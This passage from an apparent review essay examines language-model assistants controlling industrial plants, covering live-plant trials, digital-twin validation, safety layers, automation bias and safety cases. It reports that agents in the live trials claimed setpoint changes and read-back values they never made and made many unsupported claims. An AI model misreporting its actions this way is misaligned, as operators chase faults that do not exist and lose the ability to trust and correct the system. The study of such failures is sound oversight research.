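| The plant's documents through a search tool | 0.597 |

The documents contained more information than the text, but the agents used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. GLM-5.2 called the query tools in every trial and did as well with them as with the text. EXAONE-4.5-33B, a mid-sized model, called them in two of 27 trials.

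In a further experiment on the lessons of the four incidents, Joo and Kim took the two tasks where the plant text already contained the lesson and deleted it, but left the original journal entry where the agent could search for it. The scores fell from 0.885 to 0.642 and from 1.019 to 0.856 (bonus points allow a score above 1). When they put the journal entry itself into the prompt, the scores recovered. A plant that gives its assistant access to the logbook therefore can't assume that the assistant will read it, and someone has to add every change in the plant to the prompt.

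Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the trials. Its scores agreed well with a second model's on a sample of 121 trials. But the check against a human's scores covered only seven trials, and agreement was just below the level Joo and Kim had set in advance.

### Fourteen runs on the live plant

Joo and Kim then let agents change settings on the working plant. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, which was fixed code that stayed the same in all runs. The layer checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had changed something recently. It then applied the plant's usual limits for automatic changes, which covered the absolute value, the size of one step, the total change per hour and over the run, and the waiting time between changes. If the command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it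 back, and logged the command. It also logged refused commands.

In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C, and it could change only the humidity setpoint. In six runs, it had to raise the chamber temperature by about 0.6 °C, with a tolerance of 0.3 °C either way, by changing only the supply air temperature. Joo and Kim told the agent the goal but not which setpoint it was allowed to use. GLM-5.2 ran both tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran only the dew-point task.

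The agents reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from 57% to 98%. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs succeeded after about an hour. The other two started after other users' experiments had left the chamber too warm. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours, and a safety rule ended the other after five refusals in a row. Joo and Kim point out that neither run shows whether the band was reachable.

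The tasks were not hard. In one of the dew-point runs, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6% and left it there until the end. A short fixed rule could have done that, but all 14 runs used the agent, so there was no run with such a rule or an operator for comparison.

For the temperature task, a run with no commands would have been just as informative. Joo and Kim give the chamber's time constant as about three hours. They estimate that the full setpoint range could raise its temperature by about 1 °C, but that the safety layer's limit on total change allows a rise of only about 0.5 °C. If the chamber follows a simple exponential curve, it covers only 28% of the final rise in the first hour. In that hour, the largest allowed change, made at once, would raise the temperature by about 0.14 °C, and the full range would raise it by 0.28 °C. Both are below 0.3 °C, where the band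 starts, yet four runs entered the band in about an hour. Either the chamber responds faster at first than those figures imply, or it was already warming for other reasons and some of that warming is credited to the agent.

The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, or 41%. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run didn't allow agents to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The test design accounts for part of this rate, because the agents could learn which setpoint they were allowed to change only by being refused. In 11 cases they tried to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's own knowledge text recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The refusals show that an agent with sound knowledge of a plant will try to change any setting that this knowledge connects to its goal. All setting changes during the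 runs went through the layer. The runs didn't really test one of the layer's checks, because nobody else wrote to the plant during any of them.

The agents' reports were less reliable than their actions. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In the run without commands, GLM-5.2 reported five changes over three hours and ten minutes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it detected that the setpoint was still at its old value and attributed this to the plant. If a false report of an action counts as a failure, at most ten of the 14 runs succeeded.

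Joo and Kim also compared every factual claim in the agents' messages with the evidence available at that point in the run. The share of unsupported claims varied widely by model.

| Model and setting | Unsupported claims per run |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, all its runs | 24% to 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% to 19% |

GPT-5.6 Sol read the plant's data in every turn, while many of GLM-5.2's unsupported claims came in turns when it had called no tool. In two of GLM-5.2's dew-point runs, the test software put the current readings into every prompt and asked again when the model answered without a tool call. The share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38% in those runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help, although the runs with help were also shorter. GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the agents and the main judge, which would have been a serious problem if its figures had not closely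 matched the second judge's from run to run.

A false report can matter more to an operator than a missed target. The operator can see on the display when a dew point is outside its band. But if the assistant falsely reports that it has lowered a setpoint and that the plant isn't responding, the operator may look for a fault that doesn't exist. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the record of what happened, not the agent's account.

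The paper acknowledges the study's limits. The study covers one plant, nine tasks and four models in the replay tests. Where the text helped with a task, it largely stated the answer. The live runs were exploratory, with only a few for each setting. No task tested the part of the database that derives quantities from the physics of the plant.

### How engineers validate a digital twin

Trials on a live plant are slow and few, so much of the evidence will keep coming from digital twins. The value of that evidence depends on how well the twin matches the plant. Xia lists the need for precise digital representations among the main limits of language-model agents that work through a twin.

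In *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins*, Joo, Han and colleagues (2026) describe how they validated a digital twin of the Korean plant. The plant's central component is a rotating wheel coated with a material that takes up moisture. The manufacturer doesn't disclose what the material is, so the researchers had to infer its behaviour from measurements.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can match any set of readings and still be wrong about the plant. Joo, Han and colleagues adjusted only four quantities and listed the one measurement they used to set each one. They took the other values from data sheets, published material properties or direct measurement, except for one coefficient that they assumed and held fixed. The fitted twin matched three humidity readings to within 0.6 °C, but they do not count this as evidence because they had used those readings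 to fit it. They count only its predictions for measurements they had held back.

| Measurement held back | Twin | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber dew point with the wheel bypassed | 5.02 °C | 5.10 °C |
| Power of the heater that dries out the wheel | 5.42 kW | 5.17 kW |
| Supply-air temperature after a 2 °C higher setpoint | +2.19 °C | +2.0 °C |
| Chamber dew point after slowing the wheel | −0.4 °C | 0.1 °C or less |
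| Supply-air dew point after warming the chilled water by 2 °C | 0.06 °C or less | lost in noise of 0.5 to 0.9 °C |

The bypass result is the most persuasive because it comes from a different operating mode, in which a cooling coil dries the air instead of the wheel. The heater figure assumes that the two heating elements behave alike, since the plant meters only one and the researchers doubled its reading. In the last two rows, the correct response was almost no change, which is easier to predict. The paper counts the wheel-speed result as a match even though the twin's response was several times larger than the plant's.

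The researchers' most useful finding for anyone who tests an assistant on a twin is that twins with quite different simulated wheels could match the plant's normal readings equally well. They changed six properties of the simulated wheel by 20% each, at several normal operating points, and recorded how the dew points responded. The readings were sensitive to essentially one combination of the six, roughly the speed at which the wheel takes up moisture. Differences between the twins appeared only in very dry air, where three versions of the wheel material that were barely distinguishable in normal data gave results up to 8.5 °C apart.

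The same thing can happen with any twin. It may match the plant closely through months of steady production while its behaviour in an upset, when an assistant would need it most, remains almost untested. To test that behaviour, engineers have to compare the twin with measurements from unusual conditions, and they may have few or none.

Even this carefully validated twin was tested only on steady periods and small changes in settings, with no equipment faults. Below freezing, the dew-point sensors are accurate only to within 2 °C, so the twin could match their readings to half a degree and still be off by more than that. The twin also omits the plant's humidity controller, so the researchers had to leave out one comparison. They built the twin to find settings that save energy, and the evidence is good for that purpose. Anyone who wanted to use it to approve recoveries from a stuck valve would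 first have to validate it for that fault.

### Assistants already in use

Companies already use language-model assistants in industry, mostly with less authority than the agents in Korea had. The control-logic assistant at two gas power plants, described earlier, only finds and explains evidence. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California, the operator uses generative AI to search plant documents. Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for industrial controllers, which an engineer can review before it runs. In all three cases, the output affects the equipment only through a person, so even years of satisfactory use would provide little evidence of how often an assistant would choose a wrong setpoint. Researchers have given models more authority in a few physical experiments. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which versions of GPT-4o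 directly controlled the climate of a greenhouse containing living plants.

The best-known long trial of autonomous control in a chemical plant used reinforcement learning, not a language model. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR reported in 2022 that their AI controller had run a distillation column for 35 days without a break. The controller ran only that column, with a fixed set of goals, and didn't have to read manuals, explain its actions or identify the type of problem.

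That makes it a demanding comparison for language models on the kind of task Joo and Kim set, moving one measured value into a band. The Korean runs lasted hours. Thirty-five days is 840 hours, which is still a modest record by the standards of reliability testing. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who saw 840 hours without a failure would put the chance of another 840 failure-free hours at 50%, and the chance of a further failure-free year at about 9%.

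## Safeguards outside the model: command limits, protection systems and operators

None of the test results so far would justify letting a language model run a reactor by itself. But engineers have always had to design plants for valves that stick, sensors that drift and operators who make mistakes, and the argument for using an unreliable assistant follows the same reasoning. A safety layer refuses commands outside set limits, and an operator approves each action before it takes effect. If a harmful command still gets through, the protection system shuts the equipment down before it becomes dangerous. With these safeguards, the assistant's error rate would affect its usefulness but not the plant's safety.

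That is not true in practice, because the safeguards do fail, sometimes together, and some errors get past all of them.

### How engineers count layers

Engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident would happen with a given set of safeguards. They start with an event that could lead to the accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a cooling loop fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic trip fails one time in 100. The accident would then happen 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company wants a lower frequency, the engineers add a safeguard or improve an existing one.

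The multiplication works only if the layers are independent. To count as a layer, a safeguard must be able to stop the accident by itself, whatever started the event and whether or not the other layers have failed. An alarm that shares a sensor with the cooling loop doesn't count if a fault in that sensor could cause the loop to fail, because the same fault would keep the alarm from sounding.

Under this rule, if the event starts with the assistant's error, no safeguard that relies on the assistant counts. This excludes a second prompt to the same model and an alarm summary that the assistant writes. The operator counts only if they can see the problem on the plant's own displays and have time to act. HSE's figure of one failure in ten assumes a well-designed system, and an operator who knows the plant mainly through the assistant's messages may fail much more often.

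### Ten extra demands a year

A demand is an occasion when the protection system has to act. An assistant's bad setpoints can add demands and so make accidents more frequent. If a protection system fails once in 100 demands and faces one demand a year, the expected number of accidents is 0.01 a year. If an assistant then makes 1,000 setpoint changes a year and 1% of them are bad enough to create a demand, it adds ten demands a year and raises the expected number of accidents to 0.11 a year, or about one every nine years.

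| Situation | Demands a year | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 0.01 |
| Assistant without a safety layer | 11 | 0.11 |
| Safety layer stops half of the bad changes | 6 | 0.06 |
| Safety layer stops nine in ten | 2 | 0.02 |
| Safety layer stops nine in ten, and the assistant makes a tenth as many errors | 1.1 | 0.011 |

Limits on commands therefore reduce the added risk a great deal, but what remains is still proportional to the assistant's error rate.

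The calculation assumes that every demand has its own 1-in-100 chance of failure. But many protection failures persist, as when a trip valve seizes and stays seized until a test or a demand reveals the fault. If engineers test the system once a year, an average failure probability of 1 in 100 means that a hidden fault appears about twice a century. Extra demands expose each fault sooner, but each fault can cause only one accident before someone repairs it. The ten extra demands therefore raise the accident rate from about 0.007 to 0.018 a year, a factor of 2.5 instead of 11.

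The larger factor is more realistic if the trip fails because of the situation, for example if the assistant has driven the plant into a state that the trip's designers never considered. The kind of failure is hard to predict. The SIL table given earlier also doesn't cover functions needed eleven times a year. For functions needed this often, IEC 61508 limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

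### One fault behind several layers

Two independent layers that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 5% of each layer's failures come from causes that disable both, those causes alone make them fail together once in 2,000 demands. Engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor, and it can matter more than the quality of either layer.

A faulty sensor is the simplest example of a common-cause failure. One bad reading can mislead the assistant, the automatic checks and the operator at once, as in the earlier example of a frozen sensor. That leaves the protection system, which helps only if it has its own sensor. A wrong entry in a shared database can have the same effect, for instance if the safety layer and the digital twin both take a tank's maximum pressure from it.

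A shared language model is another common cause of failure. A plant might use one model to propose an action, check it against the procedures and explain it to the operator, so a single misreading of a procedure could affect all three. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues discuss this risk in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) and suggest basing the last check on a model of the physical system that shares nothing with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but expect some shared failures to remain because leading models learn from much of the same data. Hossain and colleagues found correlated errors among models from three companies, which supports that caution.

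### Does safety require three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can make a language-model agent safe, and that at least three separate layers are needed. A user layer checks the plan against instructions and rules before anything happens. An operational layer uses sensor data to determine whether the agent may act in the current situation. A functional layer monitors the action while it runs, and corrects or stops it. Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, under which it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. That guarantee then becomes the next layer's assumption. The paper's example is a robot that visits residents in a care home.

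For illustration, the paper gives the three guarantees probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the agent counts as safe only if all three hold. However the failures are related, the chance of this is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The combined success rate also can't exceed 0.90, the weakest layer's rate. If the failures were independent, it would be about 0.79. The lower bound is useful because it requires only each layer's success rate. It also shows why the weakest layer deserves the most work. If the operational layer drops to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

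In the paper, a run is unsafe if any one of these layers fails. A plant engineer could easily mistake the layers for backups, because in layer of protection analysis an accident happens only if every layer fails. With the same failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, three independent backups would all fail in 0.04% of cases, while the paper's agent would be unsafe in 21%.

Common causes also have opposite effects in the two arrangements. If the failure rates stay the same but the failures overlap more, fewer runs contain any failure, so the agent becomes safer by the paper's definition. Backups become less safe, because overlapping failures let accidents through. In one calculation, the paper assumes that all three layers fail together in 0.4% of cases, ten times the rate for independent failures. The paper warns that more joint failures mean more risk, which is right for backups but contradicts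 its own definition of safety.

Some of the published bounds are wrong or inconsistent. One formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, and the paper presents the result, 0.83, as a lower bound. It is an upper bound, and the paper's exact calculation gives a smaller number, 0.826. Another calculation, also described as exact, gives 0.857 for the same probability, but its inputs differ. The 0.857 figure implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, while the 0.826 figure assumes 2%. Bensalem and colleagues call the figures illustrative and say that the bounds are not yet certificates anyone could deploy.

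The proof that three layers are necessary depends heavily on the requirements it assumes: permission must be settled before the agent observes the world, the situation must be judged from live data, and physical behaviour must be checked while it happens. Three stages follow from these almost by definition. Under the paper's definitions, a single component that did all three jobs would be classified as three layers with hidden boundaries, so it wouldn't count as a counterexample.

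The permission requirement also fits plants poorly. Whether someone may open a vent often depends on the pressure at that moment, so nobody can decide this before checking the plant. The useful part of the argument is the more modest claim that a check can't use information that doesn't exist yet. For example, a filter that reads only the assistant's text can't detect a stuck valve. Plants already separate access rights, interlocks and trips for similar reasons. The paper has no experiments showing that three layers work better than two or four.

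### Harm within the limits

A safety layer that checks each setpoint separately can accept a harmful combination. For example, a hypothetical reactor produces 300 kW of heat, and its cooling removes 6 kW for every degree the reactor is above the 20 °C cooling water. The reactor settles at 70 °C and trips at 85 °C. The permitted ranges let the assistant raise the feed by 20% or reduce the cooling by 15%.

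| Change | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|
| None | 70 °C |
| Feed up 20% | 80 °C |
| Cooling down 15% | 79 °C |
| Both | 91 °C, so the reactor trips |

Each command passes its own check, but together they create a demand on the protection system. A limit on total change over time, such as the one in the Korean live trials, stops a setpoint from creeping upward in small steps, but it doesn't prevent this combination of feed and cooling changes. A rule covering feed and cooling together would prevent it, but only if an engineer had anticipated the problem and written the rule. Combinations that spoil the product or wear out the equipment may never reach a trip point, in which case the protection system won't stop them.

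Omitted actions are harder to catch. A safety layer that blocks bad commands can't supply a command that the assistant should have sent. A slow temperature rise may go unaddressed if the operators believe the assistant is dealing with it. In one of the Korean runs, the agent issued no command for three hours. A timer that calls a person when an expected action is late can help, but only with actions that someone listed beforehand.

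False reports like those from the Korean agents don't go through the safety layer, because they are messages to a person, not commands to equipment. An operator who trusts such a report may approve the next step when the plant isn't in the state the report describes. The approval screen should therefore show the current setpoints and measurements directly from the control system, next to the assistant's account of them.

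### When people approve wrong advice

The operator is the only one of these safeguards who might notice a bad combination, a missing action or a report that doesn't fit the readings. But people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older reviews of aviation, medicine and military systems, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks under mental load, as control room operators are during an upset.

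*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect in pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved to the other side of a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The study counts those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7%. But the 560 assessments include all the cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave in to wrong estimates, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

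The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checks in a plant can take much more work. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy plant where an operator who doubts an alert about an empty container leaves the control room for about 15 minutes and climbs a ladder to look inside. Eight such checks would take two hours of a 12-hour shift.

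These results may exaggerate the problem for trained operators, who have a strong reason to check the output because they have to live with the consequences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

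Even a careful operator may check proposals less carefully as the assistant improves. Suppose an assistant proposes ten changes a year that would trip the plant, and the operator catches nine. A better model proposes only one a year, but the operator sees so few errors that they now catch only half. The number of bad proposals has fallen tenfold, but the number that get through has only halved, from one a year to one every two years.

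### Decision support in simulated control rooms

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested decision support in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, a setting closer to a real plant upset than pathology slides or labelling tasks. The 48 volunteers, mostly students, had three faults to handle. Twenty-three worked without decision support, and the other 25 had software that detected the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and recommended specific actions. The software combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning and didn't use a language model.

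The participants with support reacted faster and performed better on two of the three faults, a failed pressure controller and a lost nitrogen supply. On the third, where the reactor could overheat, the groups didn't differ significantly.

The support also appeared to reduce people's understanding of what was happening. During each fault, the researchers asked participants about the plant's current and future state, and the group with support scored significantly lower overall. The groups did not differ significantly when they later rated their own awareness. The people with support may therefore have understood less without realising it, which is a serious weakness in someone whose job is to approve actions.

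However, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports increased awareness among 47 participants. The two papers share authors and a simulator, and are probably different analyses of largely the same experiment. The loss of awareness is therefore plausible but not established.

The evidence on mental effort is also mixed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that participants with the support were less frustrated, but their overall workload did not differ significantly. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 41 participants, found smaller pupils in the group with support (p = 0.0029), which usually indicates less mental effort, but no significant difference in heart rate, skin temperature or skin conductance.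 Less effort could mean that the software spared people needless work, or that they were following the plant less closely.

A larger study, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), separated the effect of the AI from that of simpler improvements. It divided 92 people into four groups and analysed data from 87 participants. The baseline group had neither prioritised alarms nor on-screen procedures, and each further group had one more form of support than the one before.

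| Support added | Two simpler faults | Overheating fault with a flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Few differences | Fewer failures (p = 0.034) |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one fault | No clear improvement |
| AI decision support | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | More alarms acknowledged, little else |

The AI support made people faster, but it didn't significantly change the share who failed in any of the three faults. Alarm prioritisation, a much simpler measure, reduced failures in the hardest fault. That result needs to be replicated, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between each pair of groups, and one or two would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Still, managers who want to help operators through an upset could reasonably improve the plant's alarms before buying an assistant.

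These experiments measured the benefit of useful advice, and none of the three faults included deliberately wrong advice. They therefore don't show how often an operator would stop a bad recommendation. *Shadow operator* (2023) provides more relevant evidence from a simulator of an air separation plant, where the automation made wrong decisions at set times and two operators had to take over. The fastest takeover came 114 seconds after the wrong decision. Some delay was unavoidable because the effects took time to appear, and two people are too few for a general estimate. But a reactor that warms by 2 °C a minute would heat up by almost 4 °C in that time.

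Language models could make the approval problem worse, because they explain wrong advice as fluently as right advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. A plant could test this directly by giving trained operators an assistant that is wrong in a known share of cases and counting how many of its wrong proposals they approve.

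### Advice that operators switch off

People who work in plants often describe the opposite problem. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, says that operators who see something they can't explain are "obligated to turn it off", because their job is to keep the plant safe and running. Dow has tried an AI adviser from the software company AspenTech on a couple of applications. Dow's specialists felt the adviser gave them little insight beyond their existing tools.

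*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. In the same control room, an operator may ignore a system that has been wrong several times and later too readily accept advice from one that has usually been right. Switching off unexplained advice is a sound habit, but it also discards any good advice the system would have given.

A language model weakens that habit because it can always produce an explanation. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief technologist for AI, says that a language model asked to explain a controller's behaviour would make something up. The company's adviser instead runs simulations and links each recommended option to the simulation that produced it. The operator can check that simulation, but the check is useful only if the simulation matches the plant.

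The way a system presents its advice can also reduce over-reliance. According to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. An operator can check "The cooling valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising" on a display far more easily than a page of reasoning about reaction chemistry. People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. An operator could enter a suspected cause before the assistant shows its diagnosis, though there may not be time for this during an upset.

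None of this helps an operator who doesn't understand the process. Dave Strobhar, a specialist in operator performance, told Chemical Processing about two operators on the same type of unit, both using conventional advanced control software. When a fan belt broke on a cooler, one operator realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted it to hold the feed steady and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator had a feed cut, and when someone asked her why, she could say only that the software had done it.

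## How the evidence is assembled into a case for industrial use

Before a plant gives an assistant any authority, someone has to decide whether the test results, engineering calculations and evidence about operators together justify doing so. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out that reasoning in a structured argument called a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

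### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence establishes the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence at the ends of its branches.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a stricter way to build such a tree. For example, the claim that a test was sound might rest on three subclaims: the method for judging whether results were right was sound, the procedure was sound, and the tested software is the software in use. These establish the claim only if nothing else could have spoiled the test, and Bloomfield and Rushby want that assumption written down as a side claim with its own evidence. Every step should then be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the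 claim above them must be true too.

They also ask how well the evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One of the measures they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way scores 0. Suppose the claim is that an assistant fails in 1% of runs, and the alternative is that it fails in 10%.

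| Evidence | Probability if it fails 1% of the time | Probability if it fails 10% of the time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful demonstration | 99% | 90% | 0.05 |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 90% | 35% | 0.44 |
| 50 successes in 50 runs | 61% | 0.5% | 0.98 |

The last score looks decisive only because it compares the claim with a very unreliable assistant. If the alternative is an assistant that fails 2% of the time, the same 50 successes have a weight of 0.25. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that they set no threshold for how much weight is enough.

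A doubt that could overturn part of the case is called a defeater. Some defeaters are reasons to think the evidence is too weak or irrelevant to the claim, and others are evidence that the claim is false. The people building the case must examine each defeater and either show that it is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or knowingly accept it as a remaining risk.

### A case for changing one setpoint

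A hypothetical assistant is allowed to move a reactor's temperature setpoint between 66 and 74 °C, by no more than 1 °C at a time. The reactor trips at 85 °C. The top claim is that, in steady operation, the assistant's changes will cause at most one extra demand on the protection system in ten years. The table gives one possible set of subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
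|---|---|---|
| The safety layer refuses every command outside the limits | Code review, a proof, tests at and beyond each limit | The assistant can reach the controller by another route |
| No permitted setpoint leads to a trip | Calculations and simulations for every combination of feed and cooling, and plant tests at both ends of the range | Deposits have reduced the cooling since the tests |
| The assistant rarely chooses a harmful setpoint within the limits | Independent trials drawn from the plant's operational profile | The trials included few upsets, or the scorer missed failures |
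| The reactor stays safe if the assistant stops or answers late | Tests that cut the connection and delay answers | Operators believe the assistant is dealing with a problem when it isn't |
| Operators notice and reverse bad changes | Trials in which some changes are deliberately wrong | The people in the trial knew to expect errors |
| The protection system works whatever the assistant does | Checks for shared sensors, databases and software | One faulty sensor misleads both |
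| The system in use is the one that was tested | Records of the model, prompt, tools and documents | The provider has changed the model |
| Side claim: the assistant can't cause a demand in any other way | A hazard analysis by people who run the reactor | An incident that nobody listed |

Writing out the case shows where the safety comes from. If the assistant makes 1,000 changes a year and nothing else prevents harm, at most one change in 10,000 may cause a demand. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a single demand. But if engineers can prove that no permitted setpoint leads to a trip, the top claim no longer depends on the assistant's error rate. Its errors would then affect only product quality and cost.

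The truth probably lies in between. Suppose the engineers' calculation holds except when the cooling is badly fouled, and 1% of changes happen in that condition. That is ten changes a year, of which at most one in 100 may cause a demand. A record of 299 clean trials would support this limit, but only if the cooling was badly fouled in all of them.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend designing systems so that the case depends as little as possible on the AI. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of the critical parts, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose surrounding the AI with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand. This is hard in a self-driving car, because the guard itself needs AI to recognise a pedestrian. It is easier in a reactor,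 where a guard can read the temperature from a thermometer, although the thermometer may be wrong.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, such as pedestrian detectors. A plant that buys access to a commercial language model can usually complete every stage except data and training, which it can't inspect. AMLAS allows other components to reduce the safety demands on the model, so the plant's best response is to base more of the case on the safety layer and the limits. The university's later method, *The BIG Argument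 for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole system.

A well-known objection is that safety cases become paperwork, produced to justify a decision managers have already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of recent safety cases for advanced AI models. These cases mostly justify releasing a finished model as safe by citing tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash.

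A hazard analysis for the reactor assistant should therefore start before anyone chooses a model, while it can still change the design. If the analysis shows that 74 °C is dangerous when the cooling system is fouled, for example, the engineers can lower the limit to 72 °C. To guard against wishful thinking, Bloomfield and Rushby use a countercase, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. Here, a second team would try to show that the assistant will trip the reactor within a year.

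### One answer from a small-reactor testbed

Published claims about industrial assistants rarely come with anything like this structure. For example, *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, Texas A&M University, 2025) concludes that a language model "can enhance operator decision-making" in nuclear facilities.

The testbed uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Four heaters, with a combined power of up to 15.7 kW, warm water in the first of three connected loops, and a motorised rod stands in for a control rod. A digital twin predicts how the loops will respond to a change. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, receives the current readings, the twin's predictions and a question. Its prompt includes limits of 80 °C for the water and 200 °C for the heaters. It had no tools in this test and could only write text.

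The paper prints one question and one answer. The loops were idle at about 26 °C, and the user wanted 1.89 kW of electrical power, which the researchers calculate from the heat because the testbed has no generator. The user asked for an analysis of the current state, a forecast and a list of safety concerns. GPT-4o copied several numbers correctly, recommended moving the rod to the position the twin had predicted, and advised a gradual change within the temperature limits.

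The answer also contains a mistake that the paper doesn't discuss. The twin's figures were predictions for after the power increase, but GPT-4o treated them as readings the idle system should already show. It reported that the low temperatures in the first loop indicated "insufficient heat generation" and that those in the second suggested poor heat transfer. In fact, the temperatures were low because the heaters weren't heating, and nothing was wrong. An operator who believed GPT-4o's explanation might look for a fault in a heat exchanger.

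Lim and colleagues say the assistant advised moving the rod in 5% steps with 30-second pauses and holding at 80%, and that it cited a predicted outlet temperature of 37.71 °C. None of this appears in the answer they printed, so it may come from another response. They also report that the assistant correctly flagged impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, but they don't give the number of attempts.

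In the same scenario, the twin predicted electrical power of 1.096 kW, 42% below the correct 1.889 kW. The prompt omitted this figure, so GPT-4o could not detect that, by the twin's own calculation, the twin's plan fell short of the demand. The twin also predicted temperatures 2 to 4 °C too low. This reduces safety margins, although the paper calls it a conservative bias that adds to them. If the twin predicts 78 °C and the water reaches 81 °C, the operator has approved a change that breaks the 80 °C limit. In this test the temperatures were far from their limits, so the error did no harm.

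The test shows that the software can pass live readings to a language model and return a readable answer. It provides no evidence about operators' decisions, because no operators took part. The paper also claims that the assistant reduces mental effort, which nobody measured. Supporting either claim would have required comparing operators with and without the assistant, as the formaldehyde-plant experiments did with another kind of decision support.

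### Five published results side by side

The next table compares the study by Lim and colleagues with four described earlier, on the six parts of a reliability claim. The last row gives 95% ranges calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that the trials were independent.

| Part of the claim | Lim and colleagues | Vyas and colleagues, reactor faults | Lee and colleagues | Joo and Kim, live runs | Hwang and colleagues |
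|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini with a simulation as checker | Small model trained for the task | GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.6 Sol with a safety layer | Gemma 4 31B with extra training and handbooks |
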